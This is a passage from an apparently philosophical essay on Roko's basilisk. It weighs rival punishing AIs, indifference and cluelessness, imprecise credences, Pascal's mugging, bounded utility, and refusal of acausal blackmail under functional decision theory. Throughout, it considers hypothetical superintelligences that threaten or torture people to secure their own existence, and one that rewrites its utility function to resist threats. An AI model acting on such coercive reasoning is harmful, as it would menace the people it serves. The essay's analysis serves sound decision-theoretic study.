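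The famous AI is also rather specific, since Roko described one that shares humanity's values. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* concedes that this AI "seems unlikely to exist" and then defends a broader version, which is much less famous and makes different demands. The rival to Roko's AI is not obscure either, since people who look up his argument are quite likely to read the rival-punisher objection in the same sitting.

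Sceptics can appeal to moral plausibility instead. Duncan argues that a perfect god would not refuse to save people because of innocent beliefs, so both the Christian-favouring god and the sceptic-favouring god are extremely improbable. He thinks the sceptic-favouring god is slightly less appalling, because it at least rewards people for respecting a lack of evidence. That might offset the advantage scripture gives the Christian-favouring god. Duncan concludes only that nobody can tell which god is likelier when the difference is this small, and he calls this the modest version of the objection.

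For a benevolent superintelligence, a similar argument favours *q*. Such an AI probably wouldn't torture anyone, but it would have a more understandable complaint against people who had helped a torturer than against people who had refused. The argument doesn't apply to a paperclip maximiser. Duncan discusses the corresponding case of imperfect gods, who might be cruel or unfair. He points out that moral considerations no longer make a god who favours sceptics more likely, and that scripture doesn't make one who favours Christians more likely either, because it describes a god without such flaws. An indifferent superintelligence likewise has neither moral perfection nor scripture to make one demand more likely than the other.

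### Can a wish to exist be reversed?

William Lycan and George Schlesinger defend Pascal's God on grounds of simplicity. When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists prefer the simplest. Lycan and Schlesinger think an absolutely perfect being is the simplest kind of god because its perfection implies all its other traditional attributes. Cargile's gods, by contrast, raise the further question of why each one favors a particular number.

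Absolute perfection doesn't help predict an AI's goals, because they come out of a messy training process and there is no reason to expect them to be the simplest possible. The questioner nevertheless argued from simplicity. A god who punishes disbelief has an obvious opposite, a god who punishes belief. The opposite of an AI that wants to exist is an AI that wants never to have existed, which sounds much less likely. The questioner also imagined an AI that wants to fill the universe with spherical water planets. An AI with exactly the opposite values would need a complicated goal, and couldn't satisfy it by making "anti-water planets".

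This is convincing as a point about exact opposites. One participant suggested that an AI could be so miserable that it regretted being created, but such AIs are presumably rarer than AIs that are glad to exist or don't care.

The rival-punisher objection doesn't require the rival to be an exact opposite. A thumbtack maximiser would want to exist just as much as a paperclip maximiser would, and its values are about as simple. It would punish people for helping the paperclip maximiser because they reduced its own chances of existing.

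The questioner also said that a simple punisher seems likelier than an AI that tortures people for obeying the simple punisher. That is plausible if the second AI has to be reacting to Roko's threat. But a thumbtack maximiser can object to people helping its rival, including those who gave in to a threat, without knowing why they helped.

### How much a rival would lose

The questioner suggested that Roko's threat would remain a danger if a single superintelligence ended up in control of everything. A participant replied that even if only one superintelligence will ever exist, people don't know which one it will be, so they could help the paperclip maximiser and then find themselves at the mercy of the thumbtack maximiser.

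An AI without rivals might have little reason to threaten anyone. If people were certain to build one particular superintelligence, it would not need their help to exist. It could still want them to hurry, or fear that humanity would die out or ban the technology first. But when the main danger to an AI's existence is that people will build a different one, anything that makes the first AI more likely makes the second less likely. The first AI's threat therefore gives the second a reason to make the opposite threat.

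The two motives might not be equally strong. In the earlier example of ten AI projects, the engineer raised one project's chance of success by one percentage point and lowered the other nine's combined chance by half a point, so each of the nine lost about an eighteenth of what the first gained. Any of those nine AIs would therefore have much less to gain from deterring the engineer than the first AI would from recruiting them, and so less reason to spend resources on a punishment.

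This is probably the best case for thinking that *p* is larger than *q*, although the questioner did not make it. It doesn't settle the matter, because the AI that people end up with is about eight times as likely to be one of the other nine. The motives to punish also become equal if there are only two projects and one is sure to succeed, since every percentage point one gains is a point the other loses. So the balance depends on how many serious competitors there are and how likely it is that all the projects fail. A present agent cannot work that out from the claim that AIs want to exist.

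### Would indifferent AIs act as a bloc?

Some of Pascal's defenders argue that which god a person picks matters less than picking one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jordan has argued that a person who cannot tell which god is real is like Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. The person should pick some god and hope, just as the donkey should eat from either bale. The usual reply is that a god might reward people for picking none.

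The January questioner hoped to avoid choosing between AIs by treating them as a group. The questioner thought that only a few possible AIs care about humans, and that the others could agree, without communicating, to punish people who helped none of them to exist. They would all be willing to trade human suffering for existing in more worlds. The AIs built on Earth would also probably have related values, because people would produce only a tiny portion of all possible minds. If the group acted as one agent, helping any member would be enough, and few members would punish people for helping another.

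The other participant replied that AIs indifferent to humans have no more in common with each other than with AIs that care about us. We group them together mainly because we know so little about them. A paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser both want resources such as metal and energy, which gives them a reason to fight. Having similar values doesn't help much if each AI wants all the metal for its own products.

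The rival superintelligences could all want people to build one of them rather than none. In the ten-project example, however, only half of the one point that the engineer added to the chosen project's chance of success came from reducing the chance that nobody succeeds. The other half came from its competitors' chances. A bloc could still work if the winner promised the others a share of the universe, but then people would have to predict a treaty between AIs that do not exist, including whether its members would insist on punishment.

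The other participant also suspected that AIs with roughly human values might be the largest single group, because partial successes at giving AIs human values would resemble each other, whereas failures could have almost any values. Being the largest group would not make friendly AIs a majority, and the failures may be less varied than the participant supposed, because they would come from similar training. But the argument is a reason to doubt that friendly AIs would be rare exceptions whom all the others could outvote. The questioner accepted that the threat might disappear if superintelligences agreed on norms that also protected humans, though this is a separate question from whether unfriendly ones would unite.

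The bloc argument therefore works only if several unlikely things are all true. AIs might cooperate to some extent, which would reduce *q*, but a present agent has no good reason to expect them to cooperate on this particular policy.

### Counting possible AIs

One participant tried to end the dispute by counting the possible bargainers. Anyone who wants to bargain acausally has to consider every being they can imagine, and each of those beings has to consider every possible person. The participant thought 10¹⁰⁰ was a modest estimate of the possibilities on each side. On that basis, any one bargain is worth less than the energy needed to think about it.

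*p* is the combined probability of all the AIs that would punish refusal, not the probability of one exact AI. If there were 10¹⁰⁰ equally likely AIs, a single one that threatened a loss of a billion would create an expected loss of only 10⁻⁹¹. But if 10⁹⁴ of them would punish refusal, *p* would be one in a million, as in the table. Similarly, the top card of a shuffled pack has a one-half chance of being red, even though each of the pack's roughly 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders has a negligible chance.

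The calculation also assumes that every possibility is equally likely. The participant defended this by saying that "acausal" means no information can pass in either direction, so neither side could know anything about the other. That might be true of beings in separate universes, but a superintelligence built on Earth would have records of people alive today, and people today can know something about how developers build AI. When the questioner pointed out that they shared a planet with the superintelligence, the participant replied that this was not an acausal case. The number 10¹⁰⁰ is not a reason to ignore Roko's threat, whether or not the case is called acausal.

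A better criticism is that the questioner was *privileging a hypothesis*, which means focusing on one possibility among many without evidence for singling it out. Detectives would do this if they began a murder investigation in a city of a million people by asking whether a particular dentist did it, when nothing connected her to the crime. Another participant added that small changes to the story about a superintelligence can reverse what it wants, so studying one version carefully might reveal nothing about the others.

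The questioner thought this argument proved too much, because nobody can add up all the consequences of any action, yet people make reasonable decisions by estimating the important ones. Physicists similarly get useful answers from infinite sums they can only approximate.

An approximation is good enough when the part left out is too small to change the answer, as is often true of ordinary decisions. A person choosing between two jobs can ignore the chance that one of them will indirectly lead to a war, because nothing suggests that either job is more likely to do so. In Roko's case, the neglected possibilities include the rival punishers, which determine whether *p* or *q* is larger. Studying the familiar AI more carefully would improve the estimate of *p* but leave *q* as uncertain as before. Some people conclude that *p* and *q* should not be single numbers.

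The questioner was right that uncertainty doesn't make *p* and *q* equal, but gave no good reason to think that *p* is larger. The one consideration that clearly supports a larger *p* is that an AI gains more from a helper than each of its many rivals loses. But this depends on facts about competition between developers, and it is hard to weigh against the greater number of rivals.

### Punished either way

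The LessWrong user who worried about an alien in control of a superintelligence did not find any of this comforting. If one alien punishes people for choosing chocolate ice cream and another punishes them for choosing vanilla, people may order whichever they like, but only because they "will get punished either way". On this view, the many-gods objection shows that no choice is favoured, but people could still be punished whatever they choose.

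That fairly describes what the objection proves. It gives people no reason to comply, and it cannot rule out vengeful superintelligences in the future. But the user had gone from "something might punish either choice" to "something will". In the third row of the table, a person who refuses has a one-in-a-million chance of punishment. Adding more AIs that punish compliance doesn't increase that person's risk, because they haven't complied.

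The user believed in the many-worlds interpretation, so they expected some alien in some branch of reality to issue each threat. Even then, the proportion of branches that contain a punishment matters. If it is one in a million, the user's prospects are about as good as they would be in a single world with a one-in-a-million risk of punishment.

Another participant answered the complaint by imagining infinitely many gods who reward everyone, infinitely many who torture everyone, and infinitely many worlds with no god. If the three groups are equally likely, the chance of a good or neutral outcome is two-thirds. But dividing the possibilities into three groups doesn't make the groups equally likely. Hájek gives the example of a lottery, which a person either wins or doesn't win, but that doesn't make the chance of winning one half.

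The participant was right, though, to include the possibility that a superintelligence would ignore people's past choices, never learn about them or want everyone to be happy. An AI that tortured everyone regardless of their choices would add equally to the risks of complying and refusing, so it would give nobody a reason to choose one over the other.

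## When the probabilities are unknown or extremely small

In the model of rival AIs, premise 5 holds only if (*p* − *q*)*L* > *k*, where *p* is the chance of an AI that punishes refusal, *q* is the chance of one that punishes compliance, *L* is the loss from being punished, and *k* is the loss from complying. Nobody can measure *p* or *q*. Some people treat them as equal. Others doubt that a single number could express what people know about either one, and others think both are too small to matter.

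### Equal chances by default

The *principle of indifference* is the rule of giving equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to think one more likely than another. Someone who knows only that a die has six sides would give each side a probability of one-sixth. If the principle applies to vengeful superintelligences, *p* equals *q*, and complying only wastes *k*.

When people treat unknown possibilities as equally likely, the probabilities they get depend on how they divide up the possibilities. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen showed this with a factory that makes cubes with edges up to 2 cm long. If all lengths are equally likely, the chance that the next cube has an edge of 1 cm or less is one-half. But a cube with a 1 cm edge has a volume of 1 cubic centimetre, and the largest possible cube has a volume of 8. If all volumes are equally likely, the chance is one-eighth.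 Someone who knows nothing else about the factory has no reason to prefer either assumption.

The same thing happens with AIs. Imagine three people who know equally little about the superintelligence to come:

- The first divides the possibilities into an AI that punishes refusal, one that punishes compliance and one that punishes nobody.
- The second asks how the AI might feel about its own past. It might wish it had existed sooner, wish its existence had been more likely, resent its builders' haste, or not care. In the first two cases it punishes refusal, and in the third it punishes compliance.
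- The third lists ten AIs that each make a different product, and considers helping the one that makes paperclips. That AI would punish people who didn't help it, and the other nine would punish people who did.

With *L* at 1,000,000,000, as in the earlier examples, indifference gives them very different advice:

| | *p* | *q* | (*p* − *q*)*L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Second person | 1/2 | 1/4 | 250,000,000 |
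| Third person | 1/10 | 9/10 | −800,000,000 |

The second person should comply almost regardless of what they would have to give up, and the third should refuse even if they would have to give up nothing. Nobody should trust these figures, because they come entirely from the three lists. But the first person's list is just as arbitrary as the others, so it can't show that *p* and *q* are equal.

### Two kinds of cluelessness

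Philosophers who study the distant consequences of ordinary acts have a similar problem. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman whose descendants include Adolf Hitler. The bandit could not have known this, and almost everyone is in his position, because even a trivial act can change who meets whom and which children they have. Lenman concludes that people have no idea what most of the consequences of their acts will be.

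Hilary Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that not knowing the probabilities is often harmless. Helping someone across a road might delay a driver and so lead to the birth of a tyrant, but not helping might do so too, and nothing suggests that either is more likely. Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness*. In such cases she defends a limited use of indifference, which treats the two possibilities as equally likely, so the unforeseeable effects cancel and people can decide on ordinary grounds.

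In *complex cluelessness*, people have reasons to think that one act would have better distant effects than another, reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. For example, a malaria charity saves children's lives, but it also affects the size of the future population. There are serious arguments both that this effect is good for later generations and that it is bad, and it would be strange to assume that they balance exactly.

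The alien who might want someone to order chocolate ice cream, or might want them to order vanilla, is a case of simple cluelessness. Helping to build a superintelligence looks more like the malaria charity case. An AI probably gains more from a helper than any one of its rivals loses, which is a reason to think *p* is larger than *q*. But the AI may have many rivals, which is a reason to think *q* is larger.

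A small piece of new evidence shows the difference between the two kinds. Suppose a person thinks *p* and *q* are each exactly one in a million, and then learns something that raises *p* by one in ten million. Complying now gains them 100 units and loses them 10, so they should comply. Most people who feel unsure about vengeful AIs would not change their minds over such a small change, which suggests they never thought the two chances were exactly equal.

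### Working with a range

*Imprecise credences* are a way to represent this state of mind. Instead of one probability, a person has a range of them, and treats every value in the range as admissible. Suppose that someone can say only that *p* and *q* each lie somewhere between 0 and 0.000002. With *L* still at 1,000,000,000 and *k* at 10, the expected gain from complying could be any of these:

| *p* | *q* | Expected gain from complying |
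|---|---|---|
| 0.000002 | 0 | 1,990 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | −10 |
| 0 | 0.000002 | −2,010 |

The person now needs a rule for choosing without a single expected value. The *maximality rule* excludes an option only if some other option has a higher expected value on every admissible credence. Complying does better in the first row and refusing does better in the other two, so the rule permits both.

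This makes it harder for a superintelligence to influence people. If they had a single estimate in which *p* was larger than *q*, it could always strengthen their incentive by threatening something worse. Under the maximality rule, a punishment ten times as bad makes the possible gains range from −20,010 to 19,990, and people may still do as they like. The superintelligence would instead have to convince them that *p* exceeds *q* by more than one in 100 million on every admissible credence.

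But this rule is little comfort to a frightened person, because it permits complying as well as refusing. Someone who gives up their career to help the future agent has made no mistake by this standard.

A more cautious person might compare the worst cases. Refusing could lead to a loss of 0.000002 × 1,000,000,000 = 2,000 units, and complying could lead to the same loss plus the 10 units given up in advance. This rule therefore favours refusing, by 10 units. But if the upper limit on *p* rises by just one in ten million, to 0.0000021, the worst case for refusing becomes a loss of 2,100 units, and complying is better by 90. Nobody could defend a limit of 0.000002 that precisely, so the worst-case rule gives no reliable reason to refuse or to comply. The maximality rule permits both options before and after the change.

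*Maximal Cluelessness* (Andreas Mogensen, 2021) describes a drawback of the maximality rule's tolerance. Mogensen asks whether someone who cares about everyone, including future people, must prefer giving to the Against Malaria Foundation over the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. The indirect effects of both gifts are enormous and unclear. If one charity does more good on some admissible credences and the other does more good on others, the rule permits giving to either. Anyone who uses the rule to escape Roko's argument may also lose their reasons for many things they thought they ought to do.

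In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), Adam Elga objects to using ranges of probabilities at all. He describes two bets offered one after the other. The first loses $10 if some claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Accepting both guarantees a profit of $5. Yet a person whose probability for the claim runs from 10% to 90% could be free to decline both, because each bet is good at some probabilities in that range and bad at others.

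A present agent could be equally foolish, paying 10 units on Monday to help a paperclip maximiser and 10 on Tuesday to undo the help. The maximality rule could permit each act by itself, although doing nothing would have achieved the same result for free. The obvious remedy is to judge plans instead of single acts, since doing nothing beats this plan on every admissible credence.

Even probability ranges require a list of possibilities, and people have never thought of many of the possibilities that matter, or have thought of them only under a vague heading such as "something goes wrong". In his 2025 work on this problem, which he calls *unawareness*, Anthony DiGiovanni argues that nobody is entitled to assume that the possibilities they have missed cancel out.

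People who worry about Roko's argument have imagined paperclip maximisers, thumbtack maximisers and benevolent AIs with a harsh sense of duty. A real superintelligence could punish people for reasons nobody has imagined, and for behaviour other than helping or refusing to help. This is a reason to widen the ranges, but not to raise *p* more than *q*.

### Pascal's mugging

Suppose somebody overcomes these difficulties and arrives at a single estimate in which *p* is slightly larger than *q*, but both are extremely small. Most people would then ignore the threat. Whether they would be justified depends on how bad the punishment is.

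In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens otherwise to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people, using magic powers from outside our simulated world. The arrows are a notation for huge numbers. One arrow means a power, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows repeat the operation, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows give a tower of powers of three that is 7,625,597,484,987 levels high, and four give a number that is far larger still.

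The stranger is almost certainly lying, but it is hard to assign the threat a probability low enough to offset the number of victims. A common way to assign probabilities before seeing any evidence is to favour hypotheses that short computer programs can describe. Each extra bit in the shortest program for a hypothesis halves its probability, so a hypothesis that takes 20 bits starts at about one in a million. But a very short program can compute 3↑↑↑↑3, so the number of victims in the story can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. Even after multiplying by the tiny chance that the stranger is honest, the expected number of deaths is astronomical.

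The many-gods objection does not obviously help here. Yudkowsky thinks it works against Pascal's original wager because infinite gains on both sides can cancel. With finite numbers, even a tiny difference between the probabilities leaves a tiny fraction of 3↑↑↑↑3 uncancelled, and an AI that calculated this way would base all its decisions on that remainder.

The best-known version involves a promise instead of a threat. In Bostrom's short dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger without a weapon asks Pascal for his wallet, which contains 10 livres, worth as much to Pascal as one happy day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happiness, so Pascal can expect to gain 100 days in exchange for one. He can't find a flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

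Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) argues that Bostrom's numbers are too small to show the real problem. Yudkowsky would give a random stranger less than a one in 10¹⁸ chance of having such powers. That answer fails when the stakes are a googolplex (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros), because no reasonable measure of the story's complexity makes it that improbable. An agent that considers every such story may not get a definite answer, since the expected values of its options can grow without limit as it adds more stories.

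Pascal's mugging, like Roko's threat, doesn't require a stranger who confronts the victim in person. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues Bostrom's dialogue by having the mugger address the readers. He suggests they imagine that he is secretly the next person they will speak to, with an unspoken offer of bliss in return for their wallet, which is very close to an acausal promise.

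It also shows why the acausal version is weaker. One reader of Yudkowsky's original post asked why paying the mugger should save anyone, when paying might just as easily cause the deaths. Another answered that the mugger said it would save them, and that people keep their word more often than chance. A superintelligence that does not yet exist has not said anything, so the present agent has to supply both the demand and the size of the punishment. The person who started the January 2026 exchange on LessWrong worried about torture that lasts 3↑↑↑3 years, but no AI had threatened that figure.

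### What it costs to refuse the mugger

The most direct remedy is to deny that *L* can grow without limit. An agent with a *bounded* utility function has a limit to how good or bad anything can be for it. If the largest possible loss is 1,000,000 units and complying loses the agent 10, it should comply only if *p* exceeds *q* by more than one in 100,000. With *p* at one in a million, as in the earlier example, it should refuse even if *q* is zero.

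This doesn't help anyone who thinks the threat is fairly likely. Roko's own estimate of about 1 in 500 would still give an expected loss of 2,000 units, much more than 10. The limit also has the odd consequence that a person whose losses were already close to it would hardly care if the punishment became a thousand times longer, and might accept the longer punishment to avoid a headache.

Another problem is that an upper limit on the total value of the universe would make distant facts matter in strange ways. The value of saving one more life would depend on how near the total already is to the limit, so someone deciding whether to rescue a child would have a reason to ask how many happy aliens live in galaxies that nobody can reach. Hayden Wilkinson makes a version of this objection in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022).

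An AI could have its own reasons to want such a limit. Miller and colleagues imagine someone who tells a paperclip maximiser that they control an infinite universe and will destroy the paperclips in it unless they get a small payment. Even a 10⁻¹² probability that the claim is true could be enough to make the AI pay, so it might rewrite its utility function to be immune to such threats, whereas people can't change what they care about so easily.

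*Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* points out that safety engineers work on very small probabilities every day. Buildings collapse perhaps once in a million years of use, and the rate is that low because designers, builders and inspectors each reduce the risk slightly. Pilots practise for emergencies that most of them will never meet. Many people would rather round very small probabilities down to zero than change their values, but a threshold of one in a million would imply that all this work should stop.

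A lower threshold would spare the engineers, but whether a danger fell below it would still depend on how someone described the danger. Hiller and Hasan's mugger notices that the risk of his knocking Pascal out in the next few moments can be divided into countless risks, one for each quadrillionth of a second in which he might do it. Each of these is negligible, yet Pascal is right to step back. Similarly, if a thousand kinds of vengeful AI each have a probability of one in a billion, their probabilities add up to one in a million. Someone who rounds each probability down to zero before adding them would ignore a combined risk that might exceed the threshold.

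The economist Robin Hanson proposed a penalty that grows with the number of people the mugger claims are at stake. Very few people can ever be in a position to decide the fate of a googolplex others, so anyone told that they are in that position should start by assigning it a probability of about one in a googolplex. Under this rule, which Yudkowsky calls a *leverage penalty*, the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number, because the probability falls as fast as the stakes grow.

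*Pascal's Muggle* describes someone who takes the penalty literally. The mugger tears open the sky, showing a giant image of himself at a keyboard, surrounded by blue fire. His target still refuses to believe that paying five dollars could save a googolplex of people, because no evidence a human brain can receive is strong enough to overcome odds of a googolplex to one. Later, a colleague discovers simple equations that explain dark energy perfectly. The target rejects them because they imply that humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people.

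The penalty is more reasonable with smaller numbers. Yudkowsky estimates that it gives humanity a starting probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸ of being responsible for all the life the reachable universe could support. Overcoming that takes about 226 bits of evidence, and human eyes supply around a megabit every second. Yudkowsky also describes a way to apply the penalty so that the mugger's offer counts in proportion to the evidence for it, whatever number the mugger names. An acausal threat would then count for very little, because the present agent has no evidence that anyone has made it.

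But Hanson's penalty applies to claims about affecting many people. A participant in *Tactics against antipascal mugging* notes that it doesn't apply if the mugger threatens to make one person suffer with enormous intensity. Roko's threat takes that form for each donor, who fears their own punishment. Perhaps Hanson's reasoning could extend to very long punishments, because a person with a trillion years of torture ahead of them should be surprised to find themselves in the few decades before it begins, but it would not cover a short, unimaginably intense punishment.

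Hiller and Hasan think that Pascal can keep his wallet without any of these changes. They argue that somebody else in the alley might reward him with 1,000 quadrillion happy days for refusing. That is no less likely than the mugger keeping his word, so the two possibilities cancel. On their account, the mugger's trick is to draw attention to an unlikely reward for paying while everyone overlooks the equally unlikely rewards for refusing.

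They limit this answer to cases where the possibilities balance. Pascal should not ignore the slight risk that driving his car will worsen climate change, because he has more reason to think that emissions do harm than that they do good. The stranger also admits that if the possibilities didn't balance, "then maybe he should take your offer". So their answer requires simple cluelessness. It suits a mugger from the Seventh Dimension better than a superintelligence, since people have some real reasons to think a superintelligence would punish refusal and others to think it would punish compliance. Pascal also tries refusing to give any probabilities, but concedes that he would then have no good reason to give them for anything else.

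### Why no answer is free

*Fanaticism* is the view that for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, there is some prize so large that having that chance of winning it is better than the certain benefit. The view sounds absurd, and Bostrom's Pascal looks foolish when he acts on it, but Wilkinson defends it because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He argues, for example, that people who reject it must either judge bets with the same structure inconsistently or let absurdly small differences in probability change their verdicts.

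In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show how difficult the choice is. They imagine that you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. That seems a good trade. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and each later trade again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, you have a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that works less than once in 10²¹ times, and you die that night.

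Beckstead and Thomas argue that any theory of how to value such tickets must be *reckless*, be *timid*, or reject transitivity, the principle that if *A* is better than *B* and *B* is better than *C*, then *A* is better than *C*. Under a reckless theory, every trade is worth making, even though together they exchange a sure thing for a minuscule chance of something enormous. Under a timid theory, at least one trade is not worth making, so it is sometimes better to pass up an arbitrarily large gain than to take a tiny extra risk. Bounded utility is timid, and rounding small probabilities down to zero is often timid too.

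The same chain of choices works for punishments. Most people would choose one certain day of pain over a 99.9% chance of ten days. They would also choose the 99.9% chance of ten days over a slightly smaller chance of a hundred. If they keep choosing this way and their preferences are transitive, they must prefer a certain day of pain to a chance of less than one in 10²¹ of being in pain for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ days. An acausal threat presents the same choice, with the certain day of pain standing for the harm of complying and the tiny chance of vast pain for the risk of refusing.

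Pointing out that obeying the threat would be reckless is not enough to dismiss it, because refusing on principle to act on tiny chances of vast losses also has problems, and no theory avoids all of them. But a reckless agent would take the threat seriously only if they thought complying reduced the total danger. If they gave *q* a very slightly larger value than *p*, they would go to equally extreme lengths to avoid helping.

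### Is the threat really that improbable?

The January questioner argued that Roko's argument was nothing like Pascal's mugging because people expect someone to build a superintelligence. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* supports part of this. It says that the term applies only when the stakes are very high and the probability is very small, and that people sometimes misuse it for high-stakes cases whatever their probability. *Pascal's Muggle* criticizes the same misuse.

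However, the relevant probability is how much complying changes the person's risk, not the probability that a superintelligence will exist. A mugging can begin from believable premises. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a stranger in a pub asks for a free pint. He uses no magic, relying instead on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minuscule chance that an everyday act will affect it.

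Suppose a person thinks there is a 90% chance of a superintelligence and a 20% chance that it would follow a decision theory on which such threats could make sense. They also think there is a 1% chance that it would find people in the past worth punishing, and a 1% chance that it would make the demand they have in mind. If each figure assumes that the earlier conditions hold, the probability of all four is 0.000018, or about one in 56,000. Pilots and engineers act on smaller risks than this. A few ordinary doubts do not make the probability as small as it is in Yudkowsky's mugger example.

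The other side of the dispute relies on Soares's reported view that a superintelligence could push the chance of punishment below one in 10²⁴. A person would need 24 independent doubts, each cutting the chance to a tenth, to reach that figure. Soares's reason must instead be that a superintelligence that does better by bluffing may be able to control its own behaviour extremely reliably.

An argument that puts the probability of punishment at 10⁻²⁴ might well be right, but the chance that it contains a mistake limits how low a person's own estimate can go. Suppose they are 99.9% sure the argument is sound, and think there is a one in 1,000 chance of punishment if it isn't. Their overall estimate can't be lower than 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, and the 10⁻²⁴ adds almost nothing to it.

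Fully accepting a probability of 10⁻²⁴ does not by itself solve the problem. If *L* is a billion, the expected loss is 10⁻¹⁵ units, which is small enough to ignore. But if punishments can be as bad as 3↑↑↑3 years of torture, the expected loss is still unimaginably large. As the probability falls, Roko's threat becomes more like a Pascal's mugging, and the sceptic has more need of a bounded utility function, a threshold or some other answer, each of which has drawbacks.

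The remaining one-in-a-million chance doesn't support the questioner either. If the argument about bluffing is wrong, it is wrong about thumbtack maximisers as well as paperclip maximisers, so AIs that punish compliance are also possible. The person may now have a rough idea of the size of *p* and *q*, but they still don't know which is larger. Imagining a worse punishment would raise the stakes but wouldn't help them decide whether to comply.

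## Whether refusing, or not thinking about it, requires any knowledge

Anyone who had to work out whether *p* is larger than *q* before responding to an acausal threat might never respond. They could instead refuse every threat, whoever makes it, or avoid learning enough about a threat for it to influence them. Neither response seems to require knowing anything about the future agent.

### Refusing every threat

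A *refusal policy* is a settled disposition not to give in to threats, whatever their content. Schiller argues in *Is that a threat?* that a threat is meant to change the conditions under which someone makes a decision. If the person will decide the same way regardless, the threat achieves nothing.

Suppose a future agent gains 100 units from each person who complies and loses 1 unit whenever it punishes someone for refusing. If it threatens 100 people and half of them give in, it gains 5,000 units and loses 50. If all 100 have a policy of refusing, it gains nothing and loses 100. An agent that could foresee this would have no reason to threaten them, whether it wanted paperclips or human happiness.

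Refusing works only if it means ignoring the threat rather than defying it. Someone who already gives money to alignment research and then hears Roko's argument should go on giving the same amount. If they stopped out of spite, the threat would still have changed their behaviour, and an AI that wanted less alignment research would benefit from Roko's argument. Carrying on as before doesn't require knowing what the demand is, so an unclear demand is no longer a problem.

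Yudkowsky recommended something like a refusal policy in his 2010 reply to Roko. He thought there was an "obvious equilibrium" in which people accept every acausal trade that benefits both sides and ignore every attempt at acausal blackmail, though he admitted that nobody had proved this formally. He added that a friendly superintelligence would probably cancel out the effects of whatever people did in response to real blackmail, so threateners would gain nothing even from those who gave in. That safeguard depends on someone building a friendly superintelligence, but a person can adopt a refusal policy today.

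### A blackmailer who can predict her victim

Yudkowsky and Soares support refusal with a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it became public. She has written a program that, once started, will publish it unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop it herself. She predicts her victim perfectly and runs the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

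Causal and evidential decision theorists both pay, because once the letter arrives they must lose either $1,000 or $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she blackmails them. An agent who follows functional decision theory instead compares what would happen if her decision procedure led her to pay with what would happen if it led her to refuse. If it led her to pay, she would get the letter and lose $1,000. She therefore refuses, and because the blackmailer predicts this and never runs the program, no letter arrives.

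The blackmailer doesn't have to be perfect. If she wrongly predicts payment 0.09% of the time, a victim with a policy of refusing loses 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, which is still less than $1,000. Functional decision theory therefore tells the victim to refuse even with the letter in her hand, when she knows that this is one of the blackmailer's mistakes. Above an error rate of 0.1%, it tells her to pay. (The paper's own example of a rate at which she should pay is 0.011%, apparently a slip for 0.11%.)

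Functional decision theory does not recommend refusing every threat. With the earlier figures of 1,000,000,000 units for the punishment and 10 for complying, it recommends refusing only if a person who refuses has less than a one in 100 million chance of being punished. Someone who accepts the theory still needs some idea of how often threateners punish people who were never going to comply.

They also need to know how the threatener chooses her targets. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* points out that a predictor could do better than chance without modelling anyone's reasoning. For example, Scots might tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and English people two, and the predictor might know only where each player comes from. Functional decision theory would then probably treat the prediction as a mere correlation and recommend the same choice as causal decision theory. By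 the same reasoning, it would recommend paying a blackmailer who chose her victims by nationality, because a victim's refusal would not have prevented the threat.

### Refusing when the letter has arrived

Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, thinks the advice to refuse blackmail is insane. He imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and is certain never to be in such a situation again. It may be true that people who refuse to pay seldom get blackmailed, but this person is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. Schwarz concedes that he can't prove this from premises Yudkowsky and Soares would accept, and says that they can't prove their view either.

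*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* has a more violent example. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that will burn the person to death. A long-dead predictor, who is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb there because she predicted that the person would choose the right-hand box. Functional decision theory recommends the left-hand box, since someone disposed to choose it would almost never find a bomb there and would save $100. That policy is better on average unless burning to death is as bad as losing 10²⁶ dollars. Even so, it is hard to believe that a person who can see the bomb should take that box.

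These examples are a serious problem for the theory, but less of a problem for someone considering Roko's threat. That person has received no letter and can see no bomb. They don't know whether any future agent will want to punish them, and the answer may depend on how people like them respond. They are more like a person deciding in advance how to treat blackmailers, and even Schwarz agrees that being known to refuse can be useful at that stage.

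Schwarz also shows that refusing doesn't require a new decision theory. A proud man might rather be ruined along with his blackmailer than pay her, in which case causal decision theory recommends refusing. Economists might describe him as benefiting from a reputation for irrationality. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* suggests that we could instead view a habit of refusing blackmail as a reputation for following a systematic and rational rule. Which description is right makes no difference to a threatener who cannot make him pay.

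### Giving in some of the time

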